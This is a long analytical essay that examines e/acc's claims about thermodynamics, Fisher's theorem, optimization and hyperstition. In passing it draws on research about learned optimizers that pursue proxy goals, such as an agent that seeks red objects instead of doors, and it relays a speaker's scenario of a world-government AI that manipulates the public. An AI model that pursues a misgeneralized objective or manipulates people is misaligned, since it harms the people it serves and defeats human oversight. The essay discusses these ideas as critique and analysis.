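A preference among futures needs a further argument, which Perunov, Marsland and England attempted in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014). They took a system under an outside drive and compared two states, II and III, in which it might end up. After some simplification, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities comes to

difference in internal entropy + difference in ease of return + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

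An outcome is more likely if many microscopic arrangements correspond to it and if the system could easily return from it, since low barriers make change easier in both directions. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way to the outcome, and Φ measures how much that heat varies between routes. Dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely only if it varies little between routes and the other terms do not outweigh it.

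Suppose II and III have the same internal entropy, and the routes to II give off 30 units more heat on average. The variation term is also 28 units higher for II, which subtracts 28, and II is harder to reach, which subtracts another 5. The total is 30 − 28 − 5 = −3, so III is about 20 times as likely as II, even though II dissipates much more. Perunov and colleagues state explicitly that maximizing average dissipation alone does not identify the likely outcome. The founders' version includes only the ΔΨ term.

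In the paper's simplest illustration, a particle sits in the middle of three sites, and an oscillating field periodically lowers the barrier on its left. If a leftward hop at the best moment gives off 5 units of heat, the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right. Heat and direction correspond perfectly in this example, but only because the energies were chosen to make returning equally easy from both sides. The paper also points out that a driven system can give off plenty of heat by cycling through the same states.

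England's general argument depends on the assumption that very many different outcomes are equally easy to reach. In 2015 he called this a speculative hypothesis that needs testing in particular systems, and he listed some encouraging experiments. In one, metal beads in oil under a strong voltage gathered into branching structures that dissipated energy faster than the random arrangements they started from. In another, silver particles under laser light assembled into clumps whose response to light had shifted towards the colour of the laser.

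He also gave a counterexample to the idea that dissipation must keep rising. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs and dissipates a great deal of energy, but once it shatters it absorbs very little. This is a serious problem for any argument that dissipative adaptation leads to a permanently growing civilization.

Other physicists have pursued the idea. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) describes a simple quantum system in which the favoured state is indeed the one that absorbed the most work over its history, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) studies another quantum model. Some doubt the wider framework. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports the view that England's generalized second law is unnecessary because the traditional approach already covers systems that exchange entropy with their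 surroundings. The dispute is about small, well-defined systems under a known drive, and England's idea would need strong support there before anyone could apply it to "the universe".

### From replicators to minds

The claim that evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation has more support than most of the founders' other steps. Perunov and colleagues argued that structures can adapt to their surroundings without having parents, and that when a system does consist of replicators, the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts become the same. But their claim was still about reliable dissipation, other things being equal, and biologists have good reason to expect evolution to favour efficient energy use as well. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) assumes that natural selection should favour molecular machines that use dissipation effectively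 or avoid it. For example, if sugar is scarce, a bacterium that grows equally fast on half as much of it will displace its competitors.

The founders then described intelligence as a faster form of the same adaptation. Evolution takes many generations to fit a species to a pattern in its environment, whereas a bird can learn in a morning which garden has food. The analogy is quite good, since both processes try things and keep what works. But England's equations contain no term for learning, and intelligence often reduces the energy a task needs, as when a driver plans a shorter route.

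The argument lacks even an analogy to support its claims about consciousness. Beff Jezos and bayeslord "posited" consciousness as a natural limit of intelligence, and called its appearance "a simple phase transition". When water freezes, a physicist can measure the temperature and the change in the molecules' arrangement, but the founders named no threshold or measurable quantity for consciousness. They nevertheless reassured readers that "zombie" intelligences, which would act cleverly without experiencing anything, would lose out to conscious ones. Nothing in the physics supports this, because two systems with the same energy flows are thermodynamically alike whether or not either has experiences. England avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016).

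### Meta-organisms and Fisher's theorem

The founders use "meta-organism" for a whole made of many agents, such as a company or a state, and "meta-meta-organism" for civilization, which contains all of these. The reasoning in England's 2012 preprint could, unexpectedly, extend to such wholes. England observed that atoms carry no label marking them as part of a bacterium, so self-replication exists only relative to an observer's way of classifying the system. An observer could presumably count bakeries instead of bacteria. But applying the inequality to bakeries would require measuring the rate at which a new bakery turns back into exactly the materials, money and workers that went into it, which is unlikely to be done.

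At this point the founders changed sciences. To show that competition among meta-organisms improves them, they turned from thermodynamics to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For a population with separate generations, the theorem is

change in mean fitness due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

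Fitness here means the number of offspring an organism leaves. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on fairly reliably. It excludes the effects of luck, upbringing and combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

In the founders' version, the rate of change of average fitness in "any collection of organisms" is proportional to the variance in fitness. The original theorem covers only the part of that change due to selection, and it uses only the heritable part of the variance. The founders' wording also makes the theorem sound as if it applied to companies.

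Fisher's arithmetic carries over to companies under certain conditions. Suppose a market has three types of firm, each with a third of the capital, and that each year their capital is multiplied by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 respectively. The mean growth factor is 1.0 and the variance is 0.0067. After a year, the shares are 30, 33.3 and 36.7 per cent. The mean growth factor is now 1.0067, an increase equal to the variance divided by the old mean, as in Fisher's formula.

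The example assumes perfect inheritance, so a firm that grew by 10 per cent last year will do so again. If last year's differences were pure luck and every firm draws a new growth factor at random, the expected mean stays at 1.0 however large the variance. If firms keep half of their advantage or disadvantage, the mean rises by only 0.0033. Real firms are somewhere between perfect inheritance and pure luck, since good management lasts for a while but managers leave and rivals copy their methods.

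It also assumes that the environment stays the same. If a recession lowers every firm's growth factor by 0.05, the mean falls to 0.9567, even though selection has worked as before. Fisher's theorem describes only selection's contribution, and other changes can still lower the mean. The founders sensibly wanted variance because conditions change, but the theorem they cited does not cover that case.

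If the example runs for fifty years, the fastest type ends up with about 99 per cent of the capital, and the variance falls below 0.0001. Competition has removed nearly all the variance that made improvement possible. The founders were right that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability", but they blamed its loss on top-down control alone. New variance has to come from new firms and new ideas, which a competition authority might well protect by stopping the winner from buying every newcomer.

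A footnote on network states in the July notes shows the same effect. Network states are Balaji Srinivasan's idea of online communities that become self-governing. The e/acc founders hoped that competition between network states for members and capital would lead to "convergence onto several viable models", which may be desirable but would reduce variance.

### Markets that think

The step to capitalism depends on the claim that competition typically sends resources to meta-organisms useful to civilization. Fisher's theorem does not support this claim, because fitness in the example means only growth. The firm with a growth factor of 1.1 may make a better vaccine, or it may have found a cheap way to dump waste in a river. Economists can state conditions under which profit and public benefit coincide and list many cases where they don't, but the founders gave neither the conditions nor the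 exceptions.

Still, the conclusion that capitalism is a form of intelligence is more reasonable than the argument the founders gave for it. They described intelligence as the ability to identify patterns in the environment that help a living thing acquire resources and maintain itself. Markets do something similar. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a shortage of tin. The price goes up, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know what caused the shortage. Together they adapt to the new situation, though nobody planned the overall response. This argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics, including the claims about dissipative adaptation.

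The founders' sense of "intelligence" is also very broad. Even a bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies, so calling capitalism intelligent in this sense does not imply that it understands anything or has a goal of its own. But if, as they hold, consciousness appears once an intelligence is large and layered enough, an economy of billions of people might already be conscious. Beff Jezos and bayeslord did not discuss this possibility, although it would matter a good deal to how people should treat the economy.

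The founders argued that top-down planners would fail even with complete information, such as a surveillance state might collect, because they have to reduce the economy to models that people can understand and put into words. They also argued that information decays on its way up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top damages everything below. By contrast, they saw capitalism as an intelligence spread across many levels and speeds, which works partly because no human mind has to grasp it. By the same argument, the founders would find it hard to know that the process is working towards anything good.

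The last step in the notes identifies the technocapital singularity with the "asymptotic limit" of the adaptive process. The phrase works better if the asymptote is vertical than if it is horizontal. For example, 1/(10 − t) is 1 when t is 9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it grows without bound as t approaches 10, which is a singularity in the sense of Land's "Meltdown". A horizontal asymptote, which is often what the word means, is a value that a curve approaches but never reaches, as 1 − 1/t approaches 1 when t grows. In that case the singularity would never arrive, and there would be no advent to accelerate.

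The founders never identified a quantity that grows like this, and the energy that civilization captures is a poor candidate. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. At 2 per cent growth a year, energy use would equal all of that sunlight in about 460 years. The founders proposed expanding beyond the solar system, where most free energy lies. But even a civilization that expanded in every direction at the speed of light would fill a volume that grows only with the cube of time. In the long run, that is slower than steady percentage growth, which is itself too slow to produce a singularity.

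## Whether technocapital is an optimizer in the literal sense

Read literally, the founders' physics describes technocapital as an optimizer, a system that has an objective and reliably pushes the world towards states that rank high on it. A chess program is an optimizer because it compares possible moves and plays the one with the best score. If technocapital works in a similar way, knowing what it scores highly would help predict where history is going. Otherwise, the founders need some other basis for their confidence about the future.

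Beff Jezos made the literal claim on the day the May post appeared. In the tweet beneath the post's tenth tenet, which Know Your Meme transcribes, he credited a "fractal optimization algorithm" with creating "life, intelligence, and every meta-organism we know". "Fractal" presumably means that the same pattern repeats at every scale, so one procedure shapes cells, companies and states. But an algorithm is a series of steps that can be written down, and he didn't give any.

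Verdon repeated the claim under his own name in December 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argued that arrangements of matter better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". This repeats the July notes' misreading of Crooks's theorem. He expected humanity to converge on whatever arrangement "leads to maximal growth", and he called civilization's research "a search algorithm" that explores more possibilities as more people join in. Near the end, he spoke of the "constant optimization of the whole machine".

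Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilization to an equation. Verdon replied that his was only "a statistical statement about the future" and that nobody's course was fixed. Moments later he compared thermodynamics to gravity, which applies to people whether they believe in it or not. These two answers don't fit together very well, because a statistical tendency, unlike gravity's pull on a person who steps off a roof, can have exceptions that last for centuries.

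He also gave up the idea of a singularity at a definite date. He told Fridman that growth was "just one big exponential" and that the limits of physics would keep it from becoming infinite in a finite time. This removes a mathematical problem from the July notes, but it also means that technocapital has a direction without a particular end state.

### Three standards

There is no agreed test for whether something is an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, reports that people tend to think they know optimization when they see it but have struggled to define it. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Evan Hubinger called the term notoriously hard to define and mentioned two alternatives to his own definition. The three definitions differ mainly in how much has to happen inside a system for it to count as an optimizer.

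*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition. An optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it is one, having looked through possible shapes for one that would seal. What a system achieves is therefore poor evidence that it is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick can be said to pursue an objective if the objective is to behave exactly as that brick behaves. They admit, though, that nobody knows whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal.

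In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by its behaviour rather than its internal structure. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. A tree also qualifies, since it can regrow from a stump. Billiard balls in motion do not, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

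Flint treats this robustness as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a low wall will stop it. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the wall, so the valley with the robot is a stronger optimizing system than the valley alone.

*Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people predict the weather from physical laws and a computer from what its makers designed it to do. To predict an organism, and sometimes even a thermostat, they assume that it has goals and beliefs and will act rationally on them. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has goals if this strategy predicts it well, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

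In one illustration, Dennett compares an Earthling with a Martian who knows only physics. The Earthling correctly predicts that a driver who has stopped to buy a bottle will get back into the car. This looks miraculous to the Martian, who has to calculate the path of every particle involved. Dennett explains the Earthling's success by patterns in human affairs that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations" (the passage is reproduced in Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2*). This is close to Flint's robustness, but adds that somebody has to find the pattern useful. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* accordingly recommends that people stop debating whether an AI system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know about it.

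### A river, natural selection and a market

Three familiar systems show how far apart these standards are. All three have reminded somebody of purpose, and none has a mind in charge.

| System | Internal search by an explicit objective | Robust movement to a small target | Prediction from goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | None | Yes, weakly | Adds nothing to physics |
| Natural selection | Many trials, no stored objective | For some traits, while conditions last | Good for traits, poor for the fate of species |
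| Market prices | Only inside the participants | In a single market, in calm conditions | Works better on buyers and sellers |

A river passes Flint's test the same way the ball does. Rain that falls almost anywhere in the catchment ends up at the river's mouth, and if a landslide blocks the channel, the water rises until it spills over. But a person who assumed that the river wanted to reach the sea would make bad predictions. Some rivers start near one coast, behind a ridge, and flow hundreds of kilometres to another, a course one could predict from the slope of the land.

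Natural selection is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer "to a first approximation", with the objective of inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. In a footnote, they warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny. Mutation and reproduction resemble search because they try out a huge number of variants. But some organisms simply leave more descendants than others, and no part of nature stores and consults a fitness score.

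Evolution is robust in some respects but not others. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors and evolved much the same shape because it suits swimming. But the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs changed the course of evolution, which has not returned to its earlier path. The intentional stance had a famous success with evolution in 1862, when Charles Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly thirty centimetres long and inferred that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described the moth in 1903. Assuming that selection plans ahead for the survival of species would lead to much worse predictions, since nearly all the species that have ever lived are extinct.

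Whether a market counts as an optimizing system on Flint's definition depends on how traders react. A market can return to its target quickly. Suppose that at a price p, buyers want 100 − 2p tonnes of tin a day and sellers offer 3p, so the quantities match when p is 20. If the price moves each day by a tenth of the gap between demand and supply, it approaches 20 from either side: from 40 it goes to 30, 25 and 22.5, and from 4 it goes to 12, 16 and 18. But if it moves by half of the gap, a price of 22 goes to 17, then to 24.5, and gets further from 20 each day.

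In a market, the participants do the searching, as when a factory compares suppliers or a shopper compares products, and they're all looking for different things. Some electricity markets are exceptions. Power stations send their offers to a grid operator, whose computer searches for the cheapest combination that will meet demand. That computer fully satisfies Hubinger's standard, but it belongs to a central authority that sets the objective, which is not what the founders of e/acc admire about markets.

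### What the objective might be

Applying either the search standard or the robustness standard to technocapital requires an objective or a target. Beff Jezos and bayeslord suggest several in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*: entropy production, the capture of free energy, "utility", growth, intelligence and consciousness.

In the interview, Verdon added to the list by urging people to maximize their "mutual information with the future", which would mean making the present state of the world as informative as possible about later states. But when he compared e/acc with effective altruism, he chose energy. He complained that effective altruists want to maximize pleasure, which a person can do by scrolling through TikTok forever. He said energy was physical and objective, and so "cannot be gamed".

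Imagine a bank of electric heaters in an empty desert and a data centre beside it. Each draws 1 gigawatt of electricity and sheds all of it as heat at 300 kelvin, a warm day. Entropy production is the heat divided by the temperature:

10⁹ joules per second ÷ 300 kelvin ≈ 3.3 million joules per kelvin each second

The figure is the same for the heaters and the data centre. They also use up the same amount of free energy, because nearly all the energy in electricity is free energy. The heaters are therefore as good as the data centre by the first two measures in the July notes.

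The data centre and the heaters differ on almost everything else. The data centre might help to design drugs or run a payments system, while the heaters only warm sand. The data centre contributes to growth if its customers pay more than it costs to run. It also performs tasks that need intelligence, in the founders' broad sense. Whether it is conscious is an open question, but the heaters are not conscious. Ten million people at rest also give off about 1 gigawatt, at roughly 100 watts each. They produce roughly the same entropy as the data centre or the heaters, but are far more conscious than either.

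The heaters are also a simple way to game Verdon's measure. He told Fridman that e/acc aims to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they produce and consume. A civilization reaches Type I when that power equals all the sunlight reaching its planet. About 173 million heater banks would get humanity there if someone could supply the electricity, but nobody would benefit, whereas a person who scrolls through TikTok forever gets some enjoyment from it.

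Verdon had argued earlier in the conversation that living things are special because they produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass. They do produce more heat than rocks, but a 2-kilogram fan heater gives off 2,000 watts, about twenty times the heat of a resting adult from a thirty-fifth of the mass. If heat were the objective, a household appliance would meet it better than the human body that evolution produced.

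Entropy also fails as a target if the optimizer is the universe as a whole, as phrases like "will of the universe" suggest. Flint points out that the overwhelming majority of possible arrangements of the universe's matter and energy are already at or close to maximum entropy. The supposed target therefore includes nearly everything, and Flint concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or at most an "extremely weak" one. Such a broad target can't explain why cities or microchips exist.

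### Whether the measures converge

Verdon has a good reply, part of which he gave when Fridman asked him why people find physics exciting. He answered that the ability to predict the world evolved because creatures that predict well are also better at capturing "utility, or free energy". The heaters and the data centre are equal today, but only the data centre can help people build another power station.

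If the data centre's work lets its owners add 2 per cent to their power supply every year, they will have about 7.2 gigawatts after a century, while the heaters will still draw 1. Anyone who counts energy over the whole century would then prefer the data centre, as would anyone who counts intelligence or wealth. On this view, the founders' measures give different rankings only at a single point in time. Given enough time, intelligence helps capture more energy, energy makes growth possible, and growth supports more minds. This is the strongest defence of the literal reading, and the past two centuries broadly support it, since energy use, output, population and scientific knowledge have all risen together.

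When several measures rise together, we can't tell from their history which one the process is optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues describe an AI agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, since either would have led it to the door every time. To find out which, we would have to put it in a maze with a blue door and some other red object. Energy and intelligence have likewise risen together since about 1800, so we can infer little from that history about what technocapital would do if they stopped rising together.

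Energy use and intelligence have arguably separated already. Photosynthesis captures roughly 130 terawatts, more than six times as much as humanity uses, and plants and algae have no nerve cells. A defender could answer that human energy use is growing much faster than photosynthesis and will overtake it, which may be right. But life has had more than three billion years for the two to converge, and if a defender can always ask for more time, no evidence could count against the claim.

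The claim needs a deadline, and a century would be generous for an economy that changes as fast as this one. If the societies with the most capable minds and machines held their energy use steady or cut it over that century, and rivals that used more energy did not displace them, the link between intelligence and energy use would have ended for all practical purposes. One country isn't enough to show this. Britain uses less energy than it did in 2000 and has a larger economy, but it also imports goods that other countries use energy to make.

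It would be worse for e/acc if simple self-copying machines, with little intelligence and no consciousness, captured more energy than any civilization of thinkers. Verdon has not ruled this out. When asked about aliens, he guessed that the kind most likely to turn up would be a "virally, self-replicating" probe. If such probes are what usually spreads through a galaxy, then the process he describes selects for copying and energy capture and does not require consciousness.

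### Technocapital by the three standards

Technocapital is not an optimizer by Hubinger's standard. It contains many optimizers, such as chess programs and purchasing departments, but no part of it stores a common objective and searches for actions that serve it. Verdon's description of research as a search algorithm is partly right, since thousands of laboratories do try different things, but they judge the results by different goals, such as a cheaper battery or a paper in a good journal.

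Verdon partly concedes that technocapital is not literally an optimizer. He described the goal of e/acc as getting the machine "to become self-aware" and to engineer its own growth, which suggests that it has done neither yet. Technocapital would come closest to being a literal optimizer if an institution set a target for energy or output, compared plans for reaching it, and made everyone follow the best one. That institution would be a central planner, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord argued in the July notes that central planners fail.

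Even if technocapital selected firms and people for one objective, they wouldn't have to share it. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, yet as Hubinger and colleagues note, it produced humans who choose not to have children. A market that rewards growth can also produce a founder who sells the company to become a painter.

Technocapital does better by Flint's standard, as long as the target is economic growth and the period is the last two hundred years. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and by 2021 it was above its previous level. It also recovered from two world wars and the Great Depression. Growth has no fixed end point, so there is no small set of target states, but Flint also counts a person trying to make money as part of an optimizing system, with a continuous gradient in place of a target. Verdon insists that the future is too chaotic to predict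 in detail, but a chaotic system can still move in a consistent direction, as the water in a river does when it flows downhill.

Passing this test does not make technocapital unstoppable. Flint writes that a large enough disturbance will push any optimizing system past the point where it can recover. Flint describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth passing that point, the danger swarthy had in mind in tenet 6.

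Flint also asks whether a small change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as effective. Technocapital seems to allow this, up to a point. In February 1942 American car makers stopped building cars for civilians, and the same companies were soon producing tanks and aircraft in enormous numbers, because the government had banned civilian car production and was paying for weapons. The laws of thermodynamics stayed the same while the target changed. The system's target depends a good deal on who has the money and what the law permits, and the founders' physics does not include either.

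The intentional stance works better for some predictions about technocapital than for others. "Technocapital wants to grow" is a useful rule of thumb for some purposes. It predicts that if one country bans a profitable industry, much of the work will move to another, and a person can make that prediction without knowing the name of any firm. "Technocapital wants energy" is less reliable. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, and Verdon complained to Fridman about the green movements behind the closures and the dependence on Russia that followed. A system that sought energy as steadily as he claims would not have shut down working reactors. Someone who paid attention to German voters and politicians would have predicted the closures years ahead.

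Technocapital is an optimizer only in a sense that also covers trees and, more weakly, balls that roll to the bottom of a valley. It tends to recover from setbacks and keep growing, within limits that nobody has located. That is a substantial fact about the modern economy, and a surprising one by the standards of most of history. But nothing in Verdon's physics shows that technocapital searches for the best possible future, any more than a tree does.

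## Technocapital as metaphor, joke and self-fulfilling story

If technocapital is an optimizer only in the sense that a tree is one, perhaps the founders of e/acc were speaking figuratively. Biologists write about selfish genes without meaning that genes have motives. On this reading, words like "machine", "beast" and "will" are shorthand for the combined effect of many people's separate choices under competition. A car maker buys robots because its rival has bought some, an engineer moves to a laboratory that pays more, and nobody plans the overall result.

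One way to test this reading is to rewrite a sentence so that it mentions only people, organizations, their equipment and their choices, then check whether any claim has been lost. If none has, the figure of speech was shorthand. If one has, the author was using the figure to make a claim that needs a separate argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord come close to doing this themselves when they put "will of the universe" in quotation marks and then explain it in terms of thermodynamic bias. That explanation has its own problems, but it doesn't attribute a will to the universe.

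### Three sentences rewritten

The tweet of 1 June 2022 that Know Your Meme transcribes ends with "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way." The sentence before it is about technocrats and authoritarians who want to control AI, so the beast is presumably AI. Put plainly, Beff Jezos was telling people to help engineers build AI systems without asking permission, or else to stop obstructing them. This is an instruction, so it can be wise or foolish but not true or false. The plain version keeps the instruction but loses the swagger and the hint that AI could be dangerous.

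Tenet 3 of the May post, "This force cannot be stopped", changes more when restated without the force. It becomes roughly the claim that every company and government gains more by developing technology than by holding back, so none will hold back.

Suppose ten companies each decide whether to continue with a risky technology. A company that continues earns 5 but imposes a cost of 1 on each of the ten, including itself. Each company is 4 better off continuing, whatever the others do, so all ten continue and each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5. They would all have preferred a general pause, which would have left each at 0. No company can stop the process alone, and to the companies it may well feel like a force. But if a government fined each company 6 for continuing, they would all be better off pausing, and the process would stop.

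The rewriting therefore replaces a claim of impossibility with one about incentives, which laws can change. Verdon's more recent arguments are often of this weaker kind. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, apparently recorded in mid-2026, he predicted that if America and China agreed to pause AI, they would secretly carry on because "there's too much upside", and said that a ban would mean policing every computer and every hobbyist in a basement. These are serious points about enforcement, but they don't show that it is impossible. Verdon evidently thinks it is possible too, since he told Hsu that he would rather die, or move to Mars, than let his opponents set up a world government to control AI.

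The tweet in the May post expressed confidence that nobody could melt the GPUs. But in a March 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, bayeslord had conceded that restrictions on chips were a massive risk and called this "the most fragile point in the whole stack". That is hard to reconcile with the idea of an unstoppable force.

The July notes' sentence "Capitalism is hence a form of intelligence" can be restated as a claim that prices and profits lead people to move resources towards whatever others will pay for, though nobody plans the whole. This keeps Hayek's point about tin, and it is all a reader needs if the sentence is a metaphor. The founders needed a stronger claim because they also held that the universe favours intelligence and that enough intelligence becomes conscious, and neither idea follows from a remark about prices. Verdon has since ruled out the metaphorical reading,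 telling the filmmaker John Greer, who took over from Hsu later in the interview, that capitalism is "literally equivalent" to an artificial intelligence algorithm.

He is right in one narrow case. Suppose Ann and Bob have £50 each and bet all of it on whether it will rain tomorrow. Whoever backed the correct outcome shares the £100 in proportion to the amount they bet on it. Ann puts 80 per cent of her money (£40) on rain and Bob puts 40 per cent of his (£20), so if it rains, Ann gets two-thirds of the £100. A statistician who trusted both forecasters equally at first and then applied Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would now give Ann a weight of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), which is also two-thirds. This small market does carry out a learning algorithm, but only because betting on rain doesn't affect the weather, whereas most investment affects the outcome it bets on.

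### The joke and the "only a meme" defence

Someone who speaks metaphorically still asserts something, and a good paraphrase will state it. But no paraphrase can settle whether Beff Jezos was serious about the beast, because someone who speaks ironically may not endorse the sentence at all.

According to The New Atlantis, Beff Jezos admits that his announcement of e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately silly or provocative post. Bayeslord said in 2023 that the founders had put "a joke label" on a set of beliefs that many people already held. By that account, the beliefs were sincere even though the name was a joke. In the same conversation, Andreessen introduced himself as "an un-ironic accelerationist" and argued for more technology and faster growth. Beff Jezos replied "Nailed it" when Andreessen asked whether that was e/acc.

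Verdon told Hsu's colleagues that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He said Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushed opinion on any subject to two extremes. People who feared AI already held one extreme, and he deliberately took the other, though his own opinions might lie somewhere in between. He had also found that a hundred tweets a day drew far more views than one careful post.

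The force of a Beff Jezos tweet is therefore poor evidence of how strongly Verdon believed it. But since December 2023 he has repeated the claims about thermodynamics under his own name, at length and with few jokes, so he apparently meant them seriously, even if other parts of e/acc were ironic.

Mike Solana, an ally of e/acc, denied that it was a movement and called it "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". He was writing in Pirate Wires (2023), the online publication he founded, on 2 December 2023, the day after the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White named Verdon. Solana also asked why Forbes considered the unofficial leader of a "plucky, pro-technology meme community" dangerous enough to unmask.

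Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, quoted that line and called it gaslighting. He replied that memes do not come with multiple manifestos, badges of loyalty in people's profiles or declarations that everyone who disagrees is an enemy.

Mowshowitz's facts are sound. Verdon described the July notes to Hsu's colleagues as "a proper manifesto", and Fortune (2023) reported that e/acc supporters often criticize "decels", their name for people they think are holding back progress. Mowshowitz's inference is weaker, because the same thing can be both a meme and a movement. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads by imitation, and people who have picked one up can write manifestos about it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* attributes the position that Andreessen formalized to both tech executives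 and "Twitter shitposters".

Solana's "just" is therefore wrong, because Verdon was not only joking. He said that he had been fighting for "real estate in people's minds" because public opinion shapes policy, and he counted a change in government policy on AI regulation as a win, at least for now.

Solana may still be right about many followers. Mowshowitz believed that Beff Jezos would accept an outcome in which humanity died out, but cited surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their profiles shared that view. For many others, "technocapital" could easily be a figure of speech, or a word they had never thought much about.

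### Stories that make themselves true

In the 1990s Land belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a group of theorists at Warwick University. The group used "hyperstition" to mean a story that helps to make itself true when people believe it and act on it. Avanessian and Hennig quote Land's distinction between superstitions, which are merely false beliefs, and hyperstitions, which "function causally to bring about their own reality". Land described hyperstition as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture. This circuit is much the same as the one between cloth and better looms, except that it also includes belief.

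The original idea of hyperstition was much stranger. According to the Orphan Drift Archive, Land listed four characteristics in 1995. A hyperstition makes itself real, works as a fictional time-travelling device, intensifies coincidences and is a "call to the Old Ones", the ancient gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In *Hyperstition*, Delphi Carstens (2009) asked Land what an apocalypse would reveal, and he still spoke of "an alien order of time". The Ccru's *Lemurian Time War* describes a model in which fiction "is not opposed to the real", because reality consists of fictions that shape what people perceive and do. Readers had trouble telling how much of this Land meant literally, as readers of e/acc did much later.

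Verdon, whose version of hyperstition has no Old Ones or time travel, explained it to Hsu through an idea he associates with the neuroscientist Karl Friston: a brain adjusts its model of the world to fit what it perceives, but it also acts to make the world fit the model. He compared this to a car going where its driver looks. He thinks collective beliefs steer money and talented people, and so determine which technologies get built.

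A hyperstition is a claim that can be false when someone first makes it and still succeed if enough people act on it. It differs from a description, which fails if the world doesn't match it, and from a metaphor, which fails if there is nothing true behind it. The paraphrase test doesn't suit hyperstitions, because an accurate paraphrase would tell the audience that the claim isn't true yet, which might keep it from ever becoming true.

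Land thought markets were especially prone to self-fulfilling stories. In an email quoted in Carstens's *Hyperstition* (2013), he wrote that capitalism turns "mundane economic 'speculation' into an effective world-historical force". For example, investors fund AI chips because they expect growth, and the chips produce some of that growth.

Suppose the AI industry would grow by 2 per cent a year if investors expected no growth, and each percentage point of growth they expect leads them to fund enough chips to add half a point. If they expect 10 per cent, the industry grows by 2 + 5 = 7 per cent. If they then expect 7, it grows by 5.5, and if they expect 5.5, it grows by 4.75. Growth eventually settles at 4 per cent, the rate at which it matches what investors expect. That is twice the rate if they had expected no growth, but less than the 10 per cent they first expected.

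If each expected point added 0.8 points instead, a forecast of 10 per cent would come exactly true. At 1.2 points, growth would keep rising, from 14 per cent to 18.8 and beyond. How far the story comes true depends on what the chips can do and what customers will pay for, which enthusiasm alone doesn't determine.

This example is a problem for Verdon's claim that capitalism is literally a learning algorithm. Ann's winnings were evidence that she was good at forecasting, because her bet had no effect on the weather. But investors who profit from chips may have profited partly because their own money raised the growth rate. The more a market's forecasts make themselves come true, the less we can tell from its winners' wealth who understood the world best.

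Verdon mostly uses hyperstition to criticize his opponents. He told Hsu that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, and that it would become much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. His best example is the race to build human-level AI. He argued that AI safety advocates described this technology so vividly that the heads of AI companies saw an enormously valuable product in it and recruited the people most worried about it. Greer pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky some of the credit.

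But people who fear an outcome often prevent it, as engineers do when they reinforce a dam they expect to fail. Verdon was presumably trying to help prevent a doomer victory when he described one at Hsu's request. He first said he almost didn't want to think about it. He then described a world government whose single AI manipulates the public into agreeing to anything, in a civilization that stagnates until an asteroid wipes it out.

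Hyperstition is also hard to reconcile with inevitability. Verdon called progress "inevitable" and tied it to the second law of thermodynamics in the same answer where he warned that belief can bring about catastrophe. If the outcome depends on what people believe, tenet 3 could at most be a hyperstition, meaning it is true because people accept it and don't try to stop anything, and readers could make it false by no longer believing it.

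### Loose talk or an escape route

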